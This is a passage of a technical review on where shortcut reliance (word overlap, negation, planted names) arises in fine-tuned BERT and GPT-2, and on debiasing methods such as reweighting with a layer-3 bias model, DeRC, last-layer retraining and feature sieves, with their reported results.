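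They interpret this to mean that the first feed-forward network adds features specific to the name at the name's position, and that heads in the last two layers then attend to the name and add information about the label at the last token. Head 11.2 did attend more to planted names than to random ones, and its output also favoured the associated label more strongly.

To test whether this route is enough to produce the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues left a random name in the review and patched in only the activations that the "negative" actor's name produces along the route. Without patching, the model classified 83.1% of positive reviews correctly with a random name and 63.5% with the negative actor's name. With the route patched, it classified 72.1% correctly. The route reproduced 11.0 of the 19.5 points lost, which they report as 57%. On negative reviews, where the negative actor's name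 points to the correct label, the route reproduced 11.4 of the 16.6 points gained, or 69%. The rest of the effect must take other routes, perhaps through the later feed-forward networks.

Switching off the late heads removed most of the shortcut. The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. A misleading name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points, compared with less than one point on positive reviews.

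Repeating the experiment with other actors and frequencies generally gave similar results, with important heads in the last few layers and important feed-forward networks in the first few. The rarer the planted names were in training, the more components were involved. Training may therefore dedicate a specific component, such as head 11.2, to a cue only if the cue is frequent enough.

In the experiment, information specific to the name enters in GPT-2's first layer, where a probe on the name's own token could extract it, but most of its influence on the label passes through the last two layers. A researcher who probed only the last token might not have detected the name until the upper layers. Probing only [CLS] in BERT-large carries the same risk.

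Path patching locates a computation in the fine-tuned model, but doesn't show which weights fine-tuning changed to create it. GPT-2 may have already learned to recognize the actors' names in pretraining, in which case the first feed-forward network needed little or no adjustment. The results also come from a cue tied to particular tokens, whereas word overlap is a relation between two sentences. BERT's attention, unlike GPT-2's, also runs in both directions, so BERT could process word overlap in quite different parts of the network.

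### Which layers fine-tuning changes

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained BERT-base with versions fine-tuned for three tasks, including MNLI. They calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair among 5,000 tokens, once in the pretrained model and once in the fine-tuned one. The correlation between the two sets of similarities measures how closely a layer kept its original arrangement of tokens, with 1 meaning no change.

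The lower layers changed very little, and MNLI changed the model least of the three tasks. Even at the second-to-last layer, the correlation was 0.84, though this was measured on Wikipedia sentences. The hidden states changed considerably more on sentence pairs from MNLI itself, but again mainly in the last few layers. *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning* (2020) similarly finds that attention patterns change mainly in the last layers, and extracted features in the middle and last layers.

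A correlation over all directions can miss a small change that matters. Suppose two hidden states have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.50. Fine-tuning then adds to each a component of size 0.2 in a new direction, positive if the cue is present and negative if absent. The similarity becomes 0.52 if the two inputs agree on the cue and 0.44 if they differ. A linear probe could extract the cue perfectly from the new direction, although the similarity has barely changed. Merchant and colleagues also mention that the lower layers may change little because the training signal weakens on its way from the output.

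For that reason, Merchant and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They froze BERT's lower layers, so fine-tuning could change only the layers above them. MNLI accuracy did not drop significantly until they froze the last two layers as well. Fine-tuning can therefore reach normal accuracy on MNLI without changing the lower layers. If ordinary BERT gets much of that accuracy from shortcuts, the frozen models probably do too, but Merchant and colleagues did not test them on HANS.

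They also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned what remained. In their discussion, they report that three layers were enough for accuracy comparable to the full model's, although the description of their plot puts this point at about layer 6. Either way, [CLS] in a lower layer can carry information about the MNLI label if the classifier sits directly above it. When BERT-large keeps all its layers, as in Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's experiment, the same information becomes easy to extract only near the top. We therefore can't reliably infer what a lower layer does in an ordinarily fine-tuned model from what it can learn to do.

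Changes in the upper layers could also encourage a model to rely on a shortcut by making the information it would otherwise use harder to extract. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) used linear probes to detect swapped neighbouring words (the bigram shift test). The table gives the probes' accuracy on BERT-base before and after five epochs of fine-tuning, calculated from the changes reported in the paper. Guessing would score 50%.

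| Model | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 53.6% | 75.9% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| MNLI, 7,000 examples | 52.8% | 74.3% | 75.9% | 74.4% |
| MNLI, all examples | 51.6% | 68.0% | 65.1% | 63.7% |
| QQP, 7,000 examples | 54.3% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| QQP, all examples | 55.5% | 63.3% | 55.4% | 54.1% |

Layer 2's accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. Layers 7 and 12 are a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning on all of QQP removed about half of layer 7's advantage over guessing and nearly 90% of layer 12's. Across all four properties tested, including object number, the fine-tuned models remained similar up to the middle layers.

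The size of the effect depends mainly on the number of training steps. In the table, the two QQP versions differ by 23 points at layer 12. When Mehrafarin and colleagues used the same number of training steps for both, the difference almost disappeared.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the task. After fine-tuning on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, accuracy on bigram shift at layer 12 rose by six points. A plausible explanation is that CoLA rewards attention to word order, while QQP hardly does because it has few pairs with reordered words. When fine-tuning makes word order hard to extract from the top of the network, the classification layer has little information to counter high word overlap.

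On this account, the model relies on the shortcut partly because the upper layers stop providing some information, and not only because the lower layers supply a cue. The evidence is indirect, because Mehrafarin and colleagues did not measure reliance on shortcuts, and detecting a scrambled sentence is a different task from comparing the word order of two well-formed ones. The loss was also measured with a linear probe, so the information may remain in a form that such a probe cannot extract.

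### Replacing only the classification layer

If a model's last hidden state contains both the cue and a sound alternative, its reliance on the cue may depend largely on how the classification layer weights them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a model normally, then replaced its classification layer and trained the new one on held-out data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, keeping all the other weights fixed.

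The earlier logistic model, with its easy feature A and reliable feature B, shows why this can work. Balancing the data leaves the features themselves unchanged, but A now has the right sign in only half of the examples instead of 90%. The first training step for A's weight is then ½ × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3) = 0, while the step for B's weight is still 0.5.

Two of the tests used BERT. On MNLI, the cue was a negation word, which suggests the label "contradiction". On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or neutral, the cue was a mention of a group, such as women or Muslims. Kirichenko and colleagues divided each test set into groups by label and cue and reported the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. They compared their method with Group DRO, which trains the whole model and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss.

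| Method | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| New classification layer | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

On MNLI, the new layer reduced the gap between average and worst-group accuracy by more than half, from 16.9 to 7.4 points, without any change to layers 1 to 12. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose by 14.5 points, matching that of Group DRO, but average accuracy fell by about five points.

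Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the main fault lies in how the model weights its features, rather than in the features themselves. As support, they cite *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), which found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from specialized methods such as Group DRO. On MNLI, however, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still three points higher, which may be due to better features.

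In image experiments, the method also worked less well when the cue predicted the training labels perfectly and was much simpler than the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck. They could recover the vehicle accurately from the network's last features when the digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, but not when it always did. The shortcuts in MNLI and QQP don't always predict the label, so the more favourable condition applies to them.

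The repair at the top shows that reliance on negation words can be reduced without changing the lower layers. It does not prove that fine-tuning created the shortcut at the top, because the lower and middle layers might have made the cue more prominent in the final hidden state. A new classification layer could then compensate by giving the cue less weight.

Reliance on word overlap may be harder to correct with a new classification layer, because the alternative is to compare sentence structure. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's HANS probe is a rough test of this, because training a linear classifier on the top [CLS] states with HANS labels is much like training a new classification layer. On the version fine-tuned with 16,000 MNLI examples, the probe scored 67% at layer 24, while the model's own predictions on HANS were at chance, so the final hidden state contained some usable information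 that the model did not use. After the whole model had trained on MNLI and HANS together, a probe at layer 23 reached 83%. For structural rules, then, a new classification layer probably recovers only part of what full training can achieve.

### Deleting the weights behind a shortcut

Another method searches the whole network for weights to remove. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) froze all the weights of a fine-tuned BERT-base model, trained a score for each one, and set the low-scoring weights to zero. The loss counted examples less if a bias model could solve them, so weights that help with the other examples scored higher.

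With a bias model trained on only 2,000 examples, the method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.0% to 68.7%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Removing weights with an ordinary loss raised HANS accuracy to 64.2%, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on trying to remove the shortcut.

Meissner and colleagues report that the early layers had a larger share of their weights removed than the late ones, and the attention modules had more removed than the feed-forward networks. They suggest that this may hint at where the model encodes its biases. Taken at face value, this result is the best support so far for locating the shortcut itself in the lower layers.

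But the pattern comes from a single mask, and Meissner and colleagues offer another explanation. The last layers are closely adapted to the task, so the search may remove more weights from the early layers because this reduces accuracy less. The analysis does not compare the mask with one found under the ordinary loss, which would help to separate the explanations. If both masks removed mostly early weights, the location would have little to do with shortcuts.

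Even a mask that removed shortcut weights specifically from the lower layers would not show whether those weights link the cue to the label or only carry word information that later layers link to the label. In GPT-2, for example, removing the first feed-forward network's contribution would weaken the planted-name shortcut, although the heads that shift the label are in the last two layers.

### Which version of the claim survives

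The lower layers supply information that shortcuts depend on, and this is nearly certain for single-word cues. The GPT-2 experiment adds causal evidence that a planted name's effect on the label passes largely through the first layer. A shallow model can learn to classify MNLI pairs about as well as a deep one.

Most of the evidence is against the stronger claim that the dependence on the cue first forms in the lower layers. It indicates that fine-tuning changes the upper layers, that the label becomes extractable there, and that the heads that shift the prediction are also there. Only the location of the mask in *Debiasing Masks* suggests otherwise, and it has a simpler explanation.

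Word overlap is the least certain case because none of these experiments traced it from individual tokens to the output. BERT might compare the two sentences in its first layers but hold the result at the hypothesis tokens until an attention head in a late layer moves it to [CLS]. Path patching could locate both steps, using sentence pairs that differ in overlap but are otherwise closely matched.

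A simpler experiment would test whether fine-tuning has to change the lower layers for BERT to rely on the shortcut. Researchers could freeze layers 1 to 4 of BERT-base, fine-tune the rest on MNLI and compare its accuracy on the two halves of HANS. If BERT still answered "entailment" for nearly every pair, it would have learned to rely on the shortcut above layer 4, using word information that the lower layers already held from pretraining. This outcome is likely because Merchant and colleagues' frozen models lost little accuracy on MNLI, where the overlap rule usually gives the right answer.

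## Using the lower layers to detect and reduce shortcuts

A classifier on a low layer can detect a shortcut cue even if the model's reliance on it forms in higher layers. Ghaddar and colleagues use such a classifier to identify training examples that should count less when training the main model, and to choose which tokens' hidden states to disturb with noise. They add the noise at the low layer. Reweighting the examples changes the loss for the whole network, so it can weaken reliance on a cue at any depth.

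### A bias model on layer 3

The bias model takes the hidden states of all tokens at layer 3 of BERT-base and predicts the label in four steps:

1. It gives each token a score, s_i = W_a tanh(W_e h_i), where h_i is the token's hidden state and W_e and W_a are learned weights.
2. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights a_i, which add up to one.
3. The weighted sum v = Σ a_i h_i represents the whole input.
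4. A linear layer and another softmax turn v into label probabilities.

For a task with three labels, the classifier has about 593,000 weights, compared with 110 million in BERT-base. Because it uses every token, it doesn't depend on how much information has reached [CLS] by layer 3. But it scores each token separately and adds up the vectors, so it has little ability to compare two sentences. If it detects word overlap, layers 1 to 3 have probably done most of the comparing.

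The attention weights also set how much noise each token gets. During training, Ghaddar and colleagues replace each hidden state h_i at layer 3 with h_i + a_i z_i, where a_i is the token's attention weight and z_i is a vector of random numbers with mean zero. Suppose an input has 20 tokens and the classifier puts a weight of 0.60 on "not". The noise on "not" is scaled by 0.60, and the noise on each other token by about 0.02. Layers 4 to 12 receive a less reliable version of "not", so training is more likely to make them use the rest of the input. At test time, Ghaddar and colleagues remove the noise and the bias model.

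The noise does not delete the cue. By layer 3, attention may already have copied information about "not" to other tokens. Layers 1 to 3 also keep training, so they could make the cue stand out more against the noise. If the cue is word overlap, the classifier may spread its attention over many tokens, leaving each with very little noise.

### How reweighting cancels a cue

The main model's loss on an example is −w_m log p_m, where p_m is the probability it gives to the correct label. The weight w_m depends on p_b, the bias model's probability for the same label:

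w_m = 1 − p_b if p_b > 0.8, and 1 otherwise

If the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the example has a weight of 0.05. If it gives only 0.10, the weight is 1, so the main model learns 20 times as much from this example at the same p_m.

The earlier logistic model shows why this can work. An easy feature A has size 3 and points to the correct label in 90% of the examples, while a reliable feature B has size 1 and always points to the correct label. A well-calibrated bias model that uses only A gives the correct label a probability p_b of 0.9 on biased examples and 0.1 on anti-biased ones. If every example is weighted by 1 − p_b, the first training step for A is ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 3) = 0, so A no longer has an initial advantage. The step for B is ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09.

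By the same calculation, reweighting can fail in two ways. If the bias model also used B and gave every example 0.95, every weight would be 0.05 and A would keep its lead. If it used only A but overconfidently gave biased examples 0.95, Ghaddar and colleagues' formula would give those examples a weight of 0.05 and the rest a weight of 1. The step for A would then be ½ × (0.9 × 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = −0.08, so the main model would begin by treating the cue as evidence for the opposite label.

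Ghaddar and colleagues also reweight the bias model's examples to limit its confidence. When the main model gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, they multiply the bias model's loss on that example by this probability. The bias model therefore learns mostly from examples that are already easy for the main model.

### Results and ablations

The table shows accuracy in percent for ordinary BERT-base, the full method and three versions that each lack one component. Results for the method are averages of six training runs.

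| Version | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| No noise | 83.7 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
| No reweighting of the main model | 84.0 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| No reweighting of the bias model | 81.5 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 60.3 | 89.3 | 39.7 |

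The full method gains 8.8 points on HANS, 8.7 on FEVER Symmetric and 13.0 on PAWS, and loses about one point on MNLI and QQP. Without noise, it keeps about 70% of each gain. Without reweighting the main model, it keeps almost none of the gain on HANS and about a quarter on the other two tests. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using layer 3 to find easy examples, and a smaller part from changing its hidden states.

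The noise may also help for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, since adding noise during training is a common way to reduce overfitting. Ghaddar and colleagues' ablations do not include equally strong noise on random tokens or at a higher layer, so they do not show whether the choice of tokens or layer matters.

The last row of the table is consistent with the overconfidence problem. When Ghaddar and colleagues stopped reweighting the bias model's examples, the share of training examples that the bias model solved with high confidence rose from 18% to 23% on MNLI, from 16% to 28% on FEVER, and from 30% to 44% on QQP. The main model then learned less from a larger share of the examples, and it did worse on all six tests.

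On FEVER, the bias model's training accuracy also rose, from 70.8% to 85.7%. Some of this may be memorization, but it suggests that a low layer doesn't by itself make the layer 3 classifier weak. Individual MNLI examples also suggest this, and the model can't have memorized them because they come from the development set. In one pair, "He was in tip-top condition" and "well his knees were bothering him yeah" contradict each other, with no negation or shared word to signal it. The bias model gave the correct label a probability of 0.77 without reweighting and 0.0 with it.

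This is a problem for the first step of the argument about layers, because it indicates that layer 3 contains enough information to solve some examples that the usual shortcuts don't solve. Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training a pure bias model is as important and as difficult as training the robust model.

They tried placing the classifier on layers 2 to 5 and found that layers 3 and 4 worked about equally well. They chose the layer and the two thresholds using the out-of-distribution test sets, as several earlier papers had done, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. They used the same settings for all three tasks, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

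### Adding layer 4 to the final classifier

DeRC, a method from Wang and colleagues, trains a classifier on the [CLS] state of layer 4 in the ordinary way. The method uses no noise or example weights. Wang and colleagues want this training to change layer 4 as well, encouraging it to encode more of the cues. Ghaddar and colleagues, by contrast, list only the classifier's own weights as trainable parts of their bias model.

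During training, the final classifier receives the sum of the two [CLS] states:

p = softmax(W(h₄ + h₁₂) + b)

Here h₄ and h₁₂ are the states at layers 4 and 12, and W and b are learned. At test time, Wang and colleagues remove h₄ and classify h₁₂ alone. The gradient of the final classifier's loss cannot reach layer 4 through the added connection, but it still reaches it through layers 5 to 12.

Because W(h₄ + h₁₂) equals Wh₄ + Wh₁₂, the formula adds a score from layer 4 to a score from layer 12. This makes DeRC closely related to the product of experts, which adds the scores of a bias model and a main model during training and keeps only the main model afterwards.

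Suppose there are two labels and layer 4 contributes a score of 3 in favour of the right one, while layer 12 contributes nothing yet. The probability of the right label is 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95. The gradient of the loss with respect to layer 12's score therefore has a magnitude of only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, compared with 0.5 if layer 4 contributed nothing. If layer 4 favours the wrong label by the same amount, the magnitude is 0.95. DeRC has much the same effect as reweighting, because layer 12 learns mainly from the examples that layer 4 gets wrong.

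The table shows the accuracy of ordinary models and of DeRC in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 64.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base with DeRC | 82.8 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 71.9 | 88.4 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.2 | 73.5 | 89.3 | 66.3 | 91.5 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base with DeRC | 86.4 | 78.1 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 89.2 | 60.5 |

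On HANS, DeRC scores slightly higher than Ghaddar and colleagues' method. The two papers' scores on FEVER Symmetric aren't comparable, because ordinary BERT scores 64.4% in one and 55.1% in the other. The papers probably used different versions of the test set. It has two, and *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists BERT-base scores of 55.1% and 63.1% on them. The methods' gains over ordinary BERT are similar, at 7.5 points for DeRC and 8.7 for Ghaddar and colleagues' method.

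The 26-point gain on PAWS may not come from a like-for-like comparison either, because Wang and colleagues took BERT's score from Ghaddar and colleagues and may have tested DeRC on a different part of PAWS. The 20-point gain with RoBERTa is more reliable if they tested both versions themselves.

Wang and colleagues also moved the classifier to each layer from 1 to 7. DeRC did well on all three out-of-distribution tests at every position, but slightly worse at layers 1 and 2, which they suggest is because the lowest layers lack some syntactic cues. Its success at layers 5 to 7 matters because probes extract much syntactic information best around there. The useful range therefore extends well beyond the bottom third of BERT, though Wang and colleagues did not test where it ends.

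### Weakness without a low layer

The success of these methods is consistent with the argument about layers but doesn't confirm it, because a useful bias model doesn't have to be built on a low layer.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used a separate small model, a version of TinyBERT with two layers, 128-dimensional vectors and about 4 million weights. After training on all of MNLI, it reached 66.9% accuracy on that dataset. On HANS, it classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the others, so it almost always treated word overlap as entailment.

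In 43% of 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence, the hypothesis contained a negation and the model predicted contradiction. In another 43%, the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words and the model predicted entailment. The model had not been given information about either cue.

Sanh and colleagues then trained BERT-base in a product of experts with the frozen TinyBERT. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the non-entailed half of HANS, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed half, so part of the improvement came from answering "entailment" less often. Ghaddar and colleagues report only the overall HANS score, which could hide a similar drop on the entailed half.

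TinyBERT is both shallow and small, so it can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of weakness. Utama and colleagues provide a better test because their bias model is a full 12-layer BERT-base, with its classifier at the top, trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples. They weight each example by 1 − p_b, without a threshold. The table compares three bias models, leaving out Ghaddar and colleagues' noise. Ordinary BERT-base scores 84.5% on MNLI in all three papers.

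| Bias model | Layers | What keeps it weak | MNLI | HANS, ordinary BERT | HANS, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention classifier on layer 3 | 3 | Position and reweighted examples | 83.7 | 62.4 | 68.6 |
| TinyBERT | 2 | Few weights | 81.4 | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| BERT-base | 12 | Little training data | 81.4 | 61.5 | 68.6 |

The three debiased models score almost the same on HANS, although their bias models have 2, 3 and 12 layers. This suggests a bias model's weakness matters more than its depth. The model debiased with a classifier on layer 3 loses less accuracy on MNLI, but the papers combine the bias model and the main model in different ways, so this advantage may not come from the layer. Adding a classifier to the main model is also simpler than training a separate bias model first.

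On PAWS, a gain on the hard examples again came with a loss on others. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, reweighting raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 17.6 to 69.9 on pairs with different meanings but lowered it from 48.7 to 43.7 on paraphrases.

A bias model can also be too strong. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with larger models of up to 41 million weights. With the largest, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its MNLI accuracy fell to 28%. The bias model made so few errors that those errors dominated the main model's training.

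Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, found the same limit in a method that trains a smaller and a larger model together. The loss rewards the smaller model for making good predictions alone, so it tends to learn the simple patterns and leave the complex ones to the larger model. When both models had the same capacity, the method consistently did poorly, and often worse than ordinary training. The model meant to capture the bias often matched or beat the main model on ordinary test data, which suggests that it had learned complex patterns too.

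### An experiment to separate depth from weakness

Researchers could test whether depth matters by varying it while keeping the bias models equally strong. They could attach the same attention classifier to each layer of a fine-tuned BERT-base and limit each classifier's training data so that all of them reach the same accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, such as 67%. A classifier on layer 10 would probably need far fewer examples than one on layer 3. Researchers would then use each classifier to weight the training examples for a new BERT-base, with the same formula and no noise.

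If the new models did equally well on the anti-biased half of HANS, the bias model's strength would explain the earlier results. If classifiers on layers 3 and 4 produced better models than equally accurate classifiers on layers 9 and 10, the low layers would provide a purer version of the cue. Equal performance seems more likely, at least for word overlap, because the three results in the last table are so similar.

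Researchers should report results on both halves of HANS and choose the experiment's settings on other data. They should also test the constituent rule separately, because a low layer probably has only an approximation of that cue and a middle layer might provide a better bias model for it. If it does, that would support matching the layer to the cue, but not the idea that low layers are best for all shortcuts.

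Researchers need to test the noise separately. They could add the same total amount at layer 3 and at layer 9, once distributed according to the bias model's attention weights and once applied to random tokens. The results would show that layer 3 is a good place to reduce shortcuts as well as detect them only if targeted noise had an advantage there.

### Debiased models still encode the cue

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, mostly found that shortcut cues were easier to extract from BERT's hidden states with probes after debiasing. If debiasing had removed the cues, they should have been harder to extract.

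Mendelson and Belinkov used a linear probe on the final [CLS] state to predict whether an example contains a cue. They tested three cues: a negation word in the hypothesis or claim, the word pattern behind the lexical overlap rule, and the word pattern behind the subsequence rule. Half the examples in each probing dataset had the cue, so each label took one bit to send without a probe. They measured extractability as compression, the total number of bits without the probe divided by the description length from Voita and Titov's online code. A compression of 4 means that each label took a quarter of a bit on average.

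The next table shows results for lexical overlap on MNLI. Its last column gives accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs that test the overlap rule. Debiased focal loss multiplies an example's loss by (1 − p_b)^γ, so a higher γ gives easy examples less weight. Confidence regularization trains the model to be less certain on examples that the bias model solves.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, rule wrong |
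|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Focal loss, trained jointly with TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Fine-tuning made the cue easier to extract, and every debiasing method that Mendelson and Belinkov tested on this cue made it even easier. Raising γ from 1 to 4 in the focal loss, while keeping the rest of the method the same, also increased compression, which supports the idea that debiasing causes the change.

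The relation between compression and improvement on difficult test data is less regular across methods. Confidence regularization produced higher compression than the product of experts with TinyBERT but a smaller gain on HANS. Over seven combinations of cue and dataset, the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.76 and was positive in six, but each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models. On SNLI, an older inference dataset, two methods improved HANS accuracy while making overlap slightly harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

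One explanation is that a model may need to detect a cue to avoid being misled by it. To reject "The doctor paid the actor" as a conclusion from "The doctor was paid by the actor", BERT has to stop treating shared words as sufficient evidence. It can do so by combining information about word overlap with information about who did what, and the final hidden state may then contain both. A model that has overcorrected also still depends on the cue, as in the logistic example where A's weight becomes negative. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise note that more extractable bias is not necessarily harmful.

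*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) describes DCT, a debiasing method that uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give some pairs of examples similar vectors and others different ones. The paper reports that, in the same kind of probing test, DCT reduced the extractability of several cues, while the other debiasing methods increased it. Yet DCT's HANS score in Li and colleagues' comparison is 68.3%, about the same as for reweighting methods. How easily a probe finds a cue in the final hidden state is therefore a poor guide to how robust the model's answers are.

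Mendelson and Belinkov did not probe the lower layers or test Ghaddar and colleagues' method, so it is still unknown whether noise at layer 3 makes a cue harder to extract from that layer or from the layers above it.

### Erasing easy features in image classifiers

Noise and reweighting leave it to ordinary training to decide which weights change. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, instead train the lower layers of an image classifier to remove whatever makes the label easy to predict. Their method alternates between two operations:

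- **Identify:** A small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from an intermediate layer. Its loss does not affect the main network, so it has to use features that are already there.
- **Erase:** The auxiliary network's weights stay fixed, and the layers below it train until its output is as close as possible to equal probabilities for all labels. With four labels, the target is 0.25 for each.

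The main network trains normally throughout, so its upper layers have to learn other features. In one test, colour and the shape of a digit both predicted the label perfectly during training. When Tiwari and Shenoy then randomized the colour, ordinary training gave 57% accuracy and the sieve gave 99.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The sieve helped much less when the easy feature was a digit and the harder one was a picture of a car or truck, raising accuracy from 58% to 62% when the digit was randomized.

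The method also improved results on photographs. On CelebA, a dataset of faces in which almost everyone with blond hair is a woman, accuracy at recognizing the hair colour of the exceptions rose from 52.5% to 88.0%. On BAR, where the background usually reveals what a person is doing, accuracy on pictures with unusual backgrounds rose from 35.3% to 65.8%. Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings for BAR using ordinary validation images, which avoids the problem of tuning on the out-of-distribution test set.

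They chose where to attach the auxiliary network by validation accuracy. The main network, ResNet-18, has four blocks of layers, and the best position was after the first block for one dataset, the second for two and the third for another. They warn that simple features, spurious features and features in early layers do not correspond one to one, and that a simple feature may sometimes be the right one to use. Their results therefore support intervening at an intermediate layer, but not a fixed rule about which one.

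Applying the sieve to BERT would carry two risks. Word identity is an easy feature that a sound solution also needs. Erasing "not" from the lower layers, for example, would make many contradictions impossible to recognize. The erasing step also guarantees only that the current auxiliary network can no longer predict the label. The information could remain in a form that the upper layers can extract but this network cannot, as in the example of a hidden state with two numbers.

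### Hiding cue words before layer 1

Divergence-based regularization (Li et al., 2025) changes the input text rather than a chosen layer. It first uses integrated gradients to find the words that contribute most to an ordinary model's prediction. A bias model then predicts the label from those words alone, and the more confident its prediction, the more likely the method is to mask the words during training. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the main model's label probabilities for the masked and original text.

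Masking a cue word hides it from every layer, so the method doesn't assume anything about where BERT encodes the cue. It raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.6%, while accuracy on the ordinary examples in MNLI stayed at 84.5%. Ghaddar and colleagues' method reached the same HANS score without noise. Masking also raised the PAWS score from 33.5% to 41.8%, about the same gain as theirs without noise.

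Masking the most influential words in every example worked less well than using the bias model's confidence to determine how often to mask. On the first version of FEVER Symmetric, masking every example left accuracy at BERT's original 55.1%, while using the bias model's confidence raised it to 59.2%. Some influential words are needed for a correct answer, so a method that masks words also has to distinguish shortcut cues from legitimate evidence.
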